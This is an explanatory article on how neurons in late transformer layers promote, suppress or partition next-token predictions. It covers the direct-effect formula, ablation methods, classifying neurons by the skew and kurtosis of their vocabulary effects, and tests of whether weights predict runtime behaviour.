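# Neurons that promote, suppress and erase token predictions in late transformer layers

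## What does it mean for a neuron to promote or suppress a token?

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Much of the network consists of neurons, small units that each respond to some pattern in the text and add a fixed vector to the network's running computation in proportion to the response. In the later layers, many of these vectors make some class of words more or less likely to come next. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes one neuron that raises the scores of years (the whole numbers from 1700 to 2050) and another that lowers them. Researchers call the first a prediction neuron and the second a suppression neuron. A short piece of algebra describes how a neuron raises or lowers scores, but it leaves out much of what happens when the model runs.

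### From text to probabilities

The model reads and writes tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. GPT-2, which many of the experiments in this field use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its embedding matrix holds one vector for each token, and in the medium-sized version each vector is 1,024 numbers long. When the model reads a token, that vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its own result to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have written. What a layer writes stays in the stream to the end unless a later layer cancels it.

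Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward block), which works on one position at a time. The neurons sit in the MLP block. A neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the normalized residual stream, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The outcome is a single number, its activation *a*. The neuron then contributes its output weights, a vector *w* as long as the stream, multiplied by *a*. The block adds these contributions up:

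MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ (plus a constant vector)

GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, or 98,304 in all. Because the block only adds, we can ask what one neuron contributed.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream once more. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a learned gain. The unembedding matrix holds one vector uₜ for every token t, and the dot product of uₜ with the rescaled stream is that token's logit, or raw score. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1.

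### The direct effect

Every step from a neuron's output to the logits is linear except the division inside the final normalization. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, deal with this by holding the divisor, σ, at the value it took when the model actually ran. The logits then become a plain sum of what the layers wrote. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, carry the same decomposition down to single neurons. Put together, and with the learned gain absorbed into uₜ, this gives:

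direct effect on the logit of t = a × (w · uₜ) ÷ σ

The activation *a* depends on the text and sets how hard the neuron pushes at this position. If *a* is zero the neuron does nothing, and if *a* is negative, as some activation functions allow, the push goes into reverse. The dot product w · uₜ does not depend on the text at all. Training fixes it, and it is positive for tokens the neuron promotes, negative for tokens it suppresses and near zero for the rest. The scale σ is common to everything in the stream at that position, so that the same output counts for less when the stream as a whole is large. (Holding σ fixed is a simplification, since the neuron's own output is part of what σ measures, and a few final-layer neurons act mainly by changing it.)

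A neuron's activation is a single number, so it can strengthen or weaken the neuron's whole pattern of promotions and suppressions but cannot change the pattern. For example, a neuron that suppresses all years cannot suppress "1985" without also suppressing "1970".

For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens reads the text "She was born in". Without the neuron, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The neuron has activation 2, and σ is 3. The neuron's dot product with the vector for "1970" is −1.5, and its dot products with the vectors for the other two tokens are zero. Its direct effect on "1970" is 2 × (−1.5) ÷ 3 = −1.

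| Next token | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Direct effect | Logit with the neuron | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2 | 0.67 | −1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Paris | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| the | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The probability of "Paris" rises by 18 percentage points although the neuron didn't change its logit, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the other tokens gain whatever "1970" loses. The size of the change also depends on the initial probability of the token whose logit the neuron changes. If the neuron had instead lowered the logit of "the" by 1, the probability of "1970" would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.71.

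Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every term by *e* to the power c, and this factor cancels in the division, so logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. A neuron with effects (−1, 0, 0) therefore changes the output in the same way as one with effects (0, +1, +1), and "suppresses 1970" and "promotes everything except 1970" describe the same effect. For this reason, researchers centre the logits, subtracting the average over the vocabulary, before they compare effects. In a vocabulary of three, both neurons then have effects of (−0.67, +0.33, +0.33), and either description still fits. With 50,257 tokens, lowering a few dozen of them hardly changes the average, so those few dozen are clearly below zero while the rest stay close to it, and "suppression" becomes the natural word.

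### Total effect and ablation

The formula covers only a neuron's direct effect on the logits through the residual stream, with the output of every other component held fixed. Most neurons also have an indirect effect, because later attention heads and neurons read the stream that the neuron has written to and may change their own outputs in response. The total effect includes both, and is measured by altering the neuron, letting everything after it respond, and comparing the final outputs. For example, if a neuron halfway through the network directly adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.6, the direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 0.4. For a neuron in the last MLP block, only the normalization can respond, so the two effects should be close.

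A component's direct effect on a token's logit, measured through the unembedding, can differ widely from the total effect of ablating it. McGrath and colleagues computed both effects for whole layers of a Chinchilla-type model with 7 billion parameters, using a set of factual prompts and the logit of the token the model favoured. The two correlated poorly outside the late layers. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, because later layers compensated for part of what the ablation had removed. The researchers point out that judging a component by the unembedding alone assumes that its direct effect is the only one that matters.

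Researchers measure total effects by ablation, which means overwriting a component's output during a run. The sign of the result takes some getting used to, since ablating a suppression neuron makes the suppressed token more likely. What they put in place of the original value also matters:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. In the example above, the logit of "1970" goes back up by 1.
- Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over many texts. If the average is 0.5, the logit rises by 0.75, because the ablation leaves the neuron's usual contribution in place and takes away only what was particular to this text.
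- Resample ablation borrows the activation from a run on some other text. One borrowed value is a noisy choice, so experimenters average the effects over several; McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each.

Zero ablation is the easiest method to carry out but the hardest to interpret. Many components never output zero in normal use, so zeroing them gives the later layers a residual stream unlike any that occurred in training. For direct effects, mean and resample ablation agree on average if they draw on the same texts, because the formula is linear in *a*. They can differ for total effects because the later layers are nonlinear.

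### Reading weights through the unembedding

The factor w · uₜ is the only one of the three in the formula that can be computed without any text. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by a neuron's output weights gives this dot product for every token in the vocabulary, and sorting the results shows which tokens the neuron pushes up or down most. Applying the same operation to the residual stream partway through the network is called the logit lens, and it gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped all remaining layers. Ferrando and colleagues note that the lens gives implausible predictions in some models, and that researchers have responded by training a correction to apply before the unembedding. For single neurons, the method is nearly exact in the last MLP block but less reliable in earlier ones, because it increasingly depends on the assumption that later layers leave the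 neuron's contribution unchanged.

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so the same matrix turns input tokens into vectors and the final vector into logits. The direction that raises the logit of "Paris" is therefore also the direction added to the residual stream when "Paris" is an input token. A neuron that writes against this direction both lowers the logit of "Paris" and erases the trace of "Paris" as input, and we can't tell from its output weights alone which effect training selected it for.

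Tying also affects the direct path, which runs from embedding to unembedding without passing through any layer. Elhage and colleagues argue that this path helps store which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and that there is no reason to expect the unembedding to be the inverse of the embedding. A tied matrix is poorly suited to storing these pairs because, ignoring learned gain, it must give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". It also scores a token following itself by the squared length of that token's vector, and no other token with a vector of similar length can score higher. The direct path alone would therefore favour repeating the token just read, and some other part of the network has to offset this. To check that tying had not produced their suppression neurons, Gurnee and colleagues repeated their weight analysis on the Pythia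 models and got largely the same results.

### The promotion claim and its amendment

Much of this way of interpreting neurons goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for ten random neurons per layer and marked any pattern shared by at least four tokens. One GPT-2 list included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". These patterns covered 37% of the tokens in GPT-2 and 55.1% in WikiLM, compared with 16% and 22.7% for random vectors. The final LayerNorm did not undermine this interpretation, since GPT-2's top-30 lists with and without it overlapped by 64.5% on average, while lists from random vectors hardly overlapped.

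Geva and colleagues also claim in their title that feed-forward layers work by promoting tokens rather than suppressing rivals. To test this, they took 2,000 text examples and examined the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer. In a 24-layer GPT-2, tokens that rose to first place and stayed there received a mean score of 1.3 from these neurons, with a highest score of 8.5 and a lowest of −4.9. Tokens that lost first place received a mean score of 0.1, with a highest of 4.0 and a lowest of −3.6. They concluded that a leading token usually falls because others overtake it, while the positive and negative contributions to its own score roughly cancel out.

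This is fair evidence about the network on average but weak evidence about the last layers, where the same paper contains signs of different behavior. When the team broke the scores down by layer, the leading token received strongly negative scores in layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and in the last three layers of WikiLM. They traced the extreme scores to small groups of neurons, 1.7% of the total in GPT-2, some of which they described as promoting very unlikely tokens. Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, a neuron that promotes unlikely tokens may equally well be one that suppresses likely ones. The annotation could not have shown which description was better, because the students saw only the top of each list. They would have counted a neuron as having no concept if its only pattern was at the bottom, such as thirty calendar years or thirty pronouns suppressed together.

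McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that late MLP layers often reduce the probability of the token the model favours. Gurnee and colleagues then amended the 2022 claim to say that these layers both promote and suppress concepts in the vocabulary. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end.

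## How are prediction and suppression neurons recognised from their weights?

Gurnee and colleagues classify a neuron by using the unembedding matrix to compute its effect on every token in the vocabulary, then looking at the shape of the distribution of these effects, not just the highest values. The distribution has a long right tail if the neuron strongly promotes a few hundred tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, and a long left tail if it strongly suppresses them instead. A computer can measure these shapes for every neuron in a model.

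### The procedure

To prepare the weights, Gurnee and colleagues multiply each LayerNorm's learned gain into the weights that read its output, and remove from the output weights the part that LayerNorm would subtract anyway. They then centre the logits by subtracting the average token vector from every token vector.

Next they compute the moments of the distribution, which are averages of powers:

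- Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is large if the neuron moves many tokens, or moves a few of them a long way. Its square root is the standard deviation.
- Skew is the average cube of the distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations. Cubes keep their sign, so a long tail of high values makes the skew positive and a long tail of low values makes it negative.
- Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same distance. Fourth powers are never negative and grow very fast, so a few extreme values on either side can make the kurtosis large. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

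Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but prediction neurons have positive skew and suppression neurons have negative skew. Partition neurons have high variance.

Suppose that a neuron adds 1 to the logits of 2% of tokens and nothing to the rest. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the promoted tokens lie 7 standard deviations above the mean and all the others lie a seventh of a standard deviation below it. The other 98% of tokens contribute almost nothing to the skew or kurtosis, so the skew is about 0.02 × 7³ = 6.9 and the kurtosis is about 0.02 × 7⁴ = 48. If the neuron subtracts 1 instead, the skew becomes −6.9 because cubing preserves the sign, while the kurtosis stays at 48.

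A neuron that raises half of the vocabulary by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 puts every token one standard deviation from the mean. The cubes cancel, so the skew is zero, and the fourth powers average 1, so the kurtosis is 1, the lowest any distribution can have. A search for high kurtosis would therefore rank this neuron last. But its variance is about fifty times that of the neuron in the first example, so partition neurons need a separate test.

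| Effects on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for 2% of tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.02 | 6.9 | 48 |
| −1 for 2% of tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.02 | −6.9 | 48 |
| +1 for half, −1 for half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 for 1%, −1 for another 1%, 0 for the rest | 0.02 | 0 | 50 |

The scheme has no name for the pattern in the bottom row, where a neuron promotes one small set of tokens and suppresses another. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a neuron that seems to fit this pattern. It promotes plural verbs such as "are", "were" and "have" and suppresses singular ones such as "is", "was" and "has". If the two effects are about equally strong, the skew is close to zero and its sign means little. Such neurons may be uncommon among the extreme cases, because *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*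 (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) found in preliminary experiments that the size of the skew and the kurtosis were highly correlated. Part of that correlation is mathematically necessary, since kurtosis is always at least 1 plus the square of the skew, but kurtosis can be high without any skew.

A neuron classified from its weights has the same label on every text. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies this classification to looped models, which run the same block of layers several times, but treats it as secondary evidence because the labels cannot change from one pass to the next.

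### Years, parentheses and leading spaces

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate each category with a neuron from GPT-2 medium. Their example of a prediction neuron promotes tokens for years and has almost no effect on most other tokens.

Their main example of suppression is a neuron that lowers the logits of tokens containing an open parenthesis. These tokens share a character, so a "coherent" class can be based on spelling or punctuation as well as meaning. Other neurons act on second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers.

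The partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers tokens that don't. GPT-2 counts the space before a word as part of the token, so "on" with a space in front is a different token from "on" without one. The version with the space starts a new word, while the version without it usually continues a word or follows punctuation. The neuron therefore shifts the odds between starting a new word and continuing the current one, by raising or lowering almost every token in the vocabulary.

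These are unusually clear cases. The researchers first looked for them among the 1,253 of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons that respond to the same texts in separately trained copies of the model, then computed the moments for the rest.

### Dot product or cosine

For individual neurons, Gurnee and colleagues plot the dot products, which are the logit effects themselves. For the statistics on whole models they switch to cosine similarity, which divides each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors:

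cos(w, uₜ) = (w · uₜ) ÷ (|w| × |uₜ|)

Dividing by the length of the neuron's output weights puts all neurons on the same scale. This doesn't affect skew or kurtosis, which don't depend on scale, but it does affect variance. Doubling a neuron's output weights quadruples the variance of its dot products, so without this step the search for partition neurons would partly favour neurons with long output weights.

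Dividing each dot product by the length of its token vector can change all three moments, because some token vectors are longer than others. If two token vectors have the same cosine with the neuron's output weights but one is three times as long, the neuron moves that token's logit three times as far. Dot products therefore better reflect the neuron's effect on the output. Cosines prevent a few very long token vectors from dominating the fourth powers, but they can make a neuron look closely matched to tokens whose logits it barely moves.

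How the weights are prepared also matters more for cosines than for dot products. Subtracting the average token vector shifts all of a neuron's dot products by the same amount, so their variance, skew and kurtosis stay the same. But it changes the cosines by different amounts for different tokens. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the classification to several Pythia, GPT-2 and Phi models and prepared the weights of all of them identically.

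### Where to draw the line

Gurnee and colleagues use a kurtosis of 10 as the cutoff when they compare the skews of late-layer neurons. This is a convention rather than a natural boundary. A neuron with effects as clean as those in the table would have a kurtosis above 10 for any class smaller than about 8% of the vocabulary, or some 4,200 tokens.

Real neurons also have small effects on thousands of unrelated tokens, and these background effects greatly lower the kurtosis. For example, if a neuron raises a class of 350 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 by an average of four background standard deviations, and the background is normally distributed, the kurtosis is only 4.4. At eight standard deviations it is 16. A neuron with a real but moderate preference for years could easily fall below the cutoff, so counts that use the cutoff leave out many weaker neurons.

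In OLMo-7B, an open model with 352,256 neurons, Gerstner and Schütze classed as partition neurons the 1,000 whose cosines had the highest variance. This put the cutoff at a variance of 0.0007, about three times what a random direction would give. They then raised the kurtosis cutoff until no neuron fell into both groups. A strong prediction neuron can easily pass the variance test too. For example, if 2% of tokens have a cosine of 0.3 with its output weights and the rest have zero, the variance is 0.0018.

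Gerstner and Schütze needed an excess kurtosis of about 231 to keep the groups apart. Excess kurtosis subtracts 3 so that a bell curve scores zero. On that scale, the other cutoff, 10, would be 7. Before comparing skew or kurtosis values across papers, it's worth checking which convention and which kind of similarity each paper uses. Even a neuron with equal effects on 350 of 50,000 tokens and none on the rest would fail the cutoff of 231, with an excess kurtosis of 138. The neurons that passed included 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, which together with the partition neurons make up 0.8% of the model. The two sets of cutoffs pick out such different groups that we can't compare the raw counts. Gerstner and Schütze also had to adapt the sign test, because a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

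### High kurtosis without a coherent class

High kurtosis means that a neuron's effects are concentrated on a few tokens. It doesn't measure whether those tokens are related, so thirty tokens for years and thirty random tokens give the same kurtosis if the effects are the same size. In a vocabulary of 50,257, even a single token 25 standard deviations from the mean of an otherwise normal distribution raises the kurtosis from 3 to more than 10.

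Still, high kurtosis is a useful hint. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% of those in OLMo-7B. They also found that the median excess kurtosis in a later OLMo model started near zero and rose sharply early in training, so the model learns this concentration.

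The same figures show that kurtosis alone can't reliably identify concept neurons. A cutoff at the median kurtosis of the known concept neurons would miss half of them and still include 5 to 10% of random neurons. Unless concept neurons are common, a list of the neurons with the highest kurtosis will contain many that aren't concept neurons.

Avrahamy and colleagues found one source of false positives while building a method that rotates a neuron's weight vector to maximise its kurtosis. The search often ended at "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in training and have vectors of extreme length. The researchers had to exclude known glitch tokens before they could find meaningful directions. Their method used dot products. Cosines would have removed the effect of length, but not the effect of token vectors that happen to point the same way.

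Token frequency causes a similar problem. McCormick (2025) compared neurons' input and output weights with the vocabulary and found that the closest tokens were often all very common or all very rare, so he filtered them out. A neuron that lowers a thousand very rare tokens may look like a suppression neuron, but it hardly changes the output, because those tokens already had almost no probability. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) checks for this by recording how common a neuron's 16 highest and 16 lowest tokens are. It also repeats the calculation after removing up to eight leading directions from the unembedding, the ones that account for most of the size of the token vectors.

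Low kurtosis doesn't rule out a coherent class. A neuron may promote several unrelated classes at once, and with enough of them its distribution can look much like a bell curve. Avrahamy and colleagues designed their method for these neurons. It splits each neuron's weights into up to 50 parts with higher kurtosis.

### Naming the class

To find out whether the affected tokens belong together, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test divides tokens into those that have some property and those that don't. Some of the properties come from the vocabulary itself, such as whether a token contains a digit or is written in capitals, and others come from spaCy, a program that labels grammar. The researchers first used the tests to explain when neurons activate, then applied them to the logit effects. The score is the share of the variance that the division removes:

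score = 1 − (average variance within the two groups ÷ variance over all tokens)

The average is weighted by group size. A property unrelated to the neuron scores about 0, and one that accounts for every difference between tokens scores 1.

In the earlier case of 350 tokens raised by eight background standard deviations, a label that covers exactly those 350 scores 0.31. A label that covers only half of them scores 0.15, and one that covers all of them and 1,400 others scores 0.06. The correct label scores highest, but still far below 1, because most of the variance comes from the background. The scores are therefore best for comparing labels on the same neuron.

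The tests can only find classes that someone has already defined. Years, capitals and punctuation are easy to define, but topics and concepts are much harder, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge when they apply the tests to activations. If a neuron has high kurtosis but no label fits, it may act on an unlisted class or on no class at all, and someone has to read the tokens to find out.

Sorting neurons by label also revealed clusters that act on the same tokens. For example, several neurons act on years, some promoting them and others suppressing them, and other classes of token have similar clusters. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neurons in a cluster form an ensemble, each making a partly independent estimate of whether the next token will be, say, a year, so that their errors tend to cancel. They found very few near-copies when they compared the weights of neurons throughout the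 model, which makes simple duplication a less likely explanation.

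## Do the weights predict what the neuron does when the model runs?

A neuron's output weights give only its direct effect. Researchers test how well the weights predict the total effect by changing the neuron's activation during a run and comparing the results with the weights.

### The " an" neuron

GPT-2 has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the word that follows. In 2023 Miller and Neo looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that makes this choice. They wrote a prompt that describes someone picking a pear from a pear tree, then continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the top prediction became " a".

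They then ran the lemon prompt many times, each time replacing the output of one layer with its value from the apple prompt. This is called activation patching. For each patch they calculated how much of the original preference came back:

recovery = (patched gap − lemon gap) ÷ (apple gap − lemon gap)

The gap is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the gap, and 1 means it fully restored the apple prompt's gap.

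Of the 36 MLP blocks, those in layers 0 and 31 stood out. The layer 0 block matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, possibly because it works as an extension of the embedding and so matters wherever two prompts contain different words. The layer 31 block was more interesting, with a recovery of 49%. Miller and Neo patched its neurons one at a time and found that neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so the rest of the layer made no net contribution to the choice.

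Patching showed that the neuron mattered but not how it affected the prediction. It could have raised the logit for " an", lowered the logit for " a", or written something that a later layer turned into a preference for " an". The output weights supported the first explanation. Their dot product with " an" was far higher than with unrelated tokens, and other tokens with unusually high dot products included variants such as " An" and "An". No other neuron in the model had such a high dot product with " an".

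Here the weights correctly predict the direction of the intervention's effect, but its size is harder to predict. The logit lens showed a jump towards " an" after layer 31, which made that layer seem responsible for nearly all of the shift, but patching it recovered only half of the gap. Miller and Neo suggest that a later block, in layer 33, may have continued to add evidence for " a" in the lemon run. The patching result also comes from only one pair of prompts, which took them some effort to find.

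They ran the model on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text from a varied collection. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The relationship was noisy, and the model sometimes predicted " an" even when the activation was low, perhaps because other neurons also promote it. The correlation also doesn't show that the neuron causes the prediction. Its input weights partly match " an" too, so it may amplify a preference that earlier layers have already formed.

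The activation also doesn't measure how often " an" actually comes next. The token appeared about 12,000 times in the text but was the top prediction only 1,500 times. The model may still have given it enough probability, because even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely rank " an" first if " a" is usually more likely.

A second neuron shows why the test should cover a whole class of tokens. Miller and Neo picked neuron 1921 in layer 28 because it matched " though", but its activation poorly predicted whether " though" was the top prediction. The neuron also promotes " however", and they had counted every prediction of " however" as a failure in their graph. When they searched for neurons and tokens that matched each other but few other tokens or neurons, the five best pairs all showed strong correlations.

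Output weights also don't show when a neuron will fire. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) traced neurons like these back to the attention heads that activate them. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes "number". One head activates it in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another activates it for phone and passport numbers.

### Larger tests

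Miller and Neo chose neurons with unusually clear weights. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 80 neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. They had a language model describe each neuron from its 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. They forced the neuron to a high activation while Llama continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They then gave a judge model three sets of texts, one generated with this neuron activated and two with other neurons, and had it pick the set that matched the description.

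On the Llama neurons, one description method scored 39% and a combination of methods scored 41.7%, compared with 33% for guessing. Across the models studied, descriptions based on output weights did better on this test than descriptions based on the texts that activate a neuron, and they improved with layer depth. But for a randomly chosen neuron, even the better descriptions were little help in predicting what the model would write.

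The test probably underrates suppression neurons, because a judge can hardly detect that years are missing from a text, though it can easily detect that a text is full of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also didn't separate promoted from suppressed concepts.

The weights predict a component's effect much better when its top tokens are closely related. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they selected features with closely related top tokens, removed each feature on the text that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features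 of the same size without related top tokens.

This is good evidence that a coherent list of tokens corresponds to a real effect. But Liu and Deng report the size of the change without its sign, so the result doesn't show that the features pushed in the predicted direction. The result is also about features rather than neurons, and Liu and Deng note that an earlier attempt to explain ordinary neurons by the tokens they predict mostly failed to beat its baseline. They attribute that failure to neurons that mix several concepts.

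Avrahamy and colleagues split each neuron's output weights into parts. To test a part, they removed it, inserted the remaining vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat its input, and counted the tokens in the output. Tokens belonging to the removed part became 87 to 90% less frequent, while removing a different part made them slightly more frequent on average. The model can evidently decode these tokens from the vector, but the experiment doesn't measure how the neuron affects predictions on ordinary text.

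In the most recent work, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 answer questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to the new answer, then reset the top ones to their activations from the question without "not". This shifted the model's preference between the two answers more than resetting random neurons did. The output weights of some of these neurons, projected through the unembedding, promote particular alternatives, such as "Paris". Because Yoon and colleagues selected neurons by their effects and only then examined the weights, their result doesn't measure how often a clear set of weights is misleading.

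### A shift that the token list misses

A component can also change the prediction even when neither relevant token is near the top of its list. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found an example in GPT-2 small, using 225 prompts that ask for a country's capital. The logit lens gives the country a higher probability than its capital before the MLP block in layer 10, and a lower one after it. Yet when Lv and colleagues applied the unembedding to the block's output alone, both tokens had a probability of about zero.

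The block's output has a cosine similarity of 0.048 with the token vector for France and 0.034 with the one for Paris. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the cosine similarity between two random vectors in that many dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.036. By this measure, the output is about as closely aligned with France and Paris as a random vector would be.

But the order of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If X is the country and Y the capital, adding the output *m* to the stream changes that difference by:

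m · (u_Y − u_X) ÷ σ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country's logit is 10.0 and the capital's is 9.6. If the MLP adds 0.2 to the first and 0.9 to the second, the capital moves ahead, 10.5 to 10.2. The same MLP might add 3 to hundreds of irrelevant tokens that started far behind, which would put them at the top of the list of tokens it promotes most but still leave their logits well below the capital's. The MLP's output can be nearly perpendicular to both the country and capital token vectors, but not exactly, because an exactly perpendicular output couldn't have changed their order.

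To check this explanation, Lv and colleagues projected the output onto the plane containing the two token vectors, which removes everything that has no direct effect on either token. The cosine between this projection and the direction from country to capital, u_Y − u_X, was 0.361. This is weak evidence, because a random vector in the plane would have a higher cosine 38% of the time.

They got a much clearer result for one part of the output. They used linear regression to approximate the MLP's output as a weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs and the incoming stream, plus a constant vector called the intercept. After projection, the intercept had a cosine of 0.946 with the direction from country to capital. For a single pair, a random vector would have a cosine that high about one time in ten. The regression seems to fit well, since replacing the real MLP outputs with the approximations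 barely changed the capital's average logit (13.08 and 13.15 in the two versions).

The intercept is the same for every prompt, so it can't contain the answer to a particular question. It can push the model from countries towards capitals in general, but the information that the capital is Paris must come from elsewhere. One attention head in layer 9 already writes some capital names into the stream.

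The published cosines don't fully explain the change of order. The output could favour the capital despite its lower cosine only if the capital's token vector were at least 1.41 times as long as the country's. But then the capital would already have been ahead before the MLP, where the cosines are 0.213 for the country and 0.197 for the capital. The figures may be averages over prompts and may leave out the learned gain, so the change in the probabilities is firmer evidence than the cosines.

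This case concerns the output of a whole MLP block, which in GPT-2 small is the sum of 3,072 neurons' contributions. It shows that many small contributions, none of them visible in a list of top tokens, could together determine which of two answers the model gives, but it doesn't show that any one neuron's weights are misleading. Lv and colleagues advise caution when applying the logit lens to the outputs of MLPs and attention heads.

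### When the weights are a reliable guide

Suppose that we change a neuron's activation by Δa and let everything after it respond. Call the normalization scale σ before the change and σ′ after it. Leaving aside LayerNorm's constant term, the new logit of token t is:

new logit = (σ ÷ σ′) × (old logit + Δa(w · uₜ) ÷ σ + Rₜ)

Rₜ is how much later components raise or lower the logit because the neuron changed. The weights give us only w · uₜ. They predict the change in the logit well if we know Δa, Rₜ is small, and σ′ is close to σ.

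The first condition concerns the sign of the activation as well as its size. In GPT-2, activations can't fall below about −0.17, so a neuron that suppresses years when it fires can promote them only very slightly when its activation is negative. In gated models the activation can be strongly negative, so the same weights can also promote years.

Rₜ is zero for a neuron in the last MLP block. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) shows how specific such a neuron can be. It studies a model that solves number puzzles and has neurons in its final layer linked to particular cells of the board. On 1,000 boards where two cells could each hold only one digit, mean-ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the logit of that cell's correct digit by 11.4 and raised the logit for the other cell by only 0.66.

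In earlier layers, Rₜ can be large. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a later attention head can cancel so much of an earlier head's output that the true effect has the opposite sign to the direct one. The same can happen to a neuron. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that when a component acts mainly through later ones, the unembedding picks up a side effect on the direct path, and the interpretation may be plausible but wrong. However, the " an" neuron's weights point in the right direction even though four layers follow it, so depth alone doesn't determine whether the weights are misleading.

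The normalization scale can also cause large errors. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated the direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small twice, first with the scale frozen, then by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and letting the scale adjust. The two results differed by an average of 49% of the typical effect. The difference was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

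The formula shows that such errors come from changes in the scale. If a token's centred logit is 14 and the scale falls by 1%, the logit rises by about 0.14 even if the component has no direct effect on that token. That error is small for a neuron that moves the logit by 2, but larger than the whole effect of a neuron that moves it by 0.1. Most single neurons write short vectors that barely change the scale, so the 49% found for attention heads is probably too pessimistic for them. The exceptions are neurons that act mainly through the normalization.

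Some models, such as Gemma 3, also normalize the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, so a prediction from the weights has to include that normalization.

### Checking a suppression neuron

These conditions suggest a procedure for testing a candidate. In the example, which uses invented numbers throughout, the candidate seems to suppress years.

1. Choose the class of tokens from the weights alone, before looking at any results. Here the average dot product with the year tokens is −2.
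2. Record the neuron's activations on ordinary text, including their sign. Here the average is 0.5. At the position we want to test, the activation is 3 and σ is 5.
3. Predict the result of mean ablation. The activation will fall by 2.5, so the logits of years should rise by (−2.5) × (−2) ÷ 5 = 1.
4. Ablate the neuron with all later components and the final scale frozen. The result should match the prediction almost exactly. If it doesn't, the calculation has probably left out a step, such as an extra normalization.
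5. Let the later layers respond, but keep the final scale frozen. The change from the previous run is the later layers' contribution.
6. Release the scale as well, which gives the total effect.
7. In every run, add up the probabilities of all the tokens in the class.

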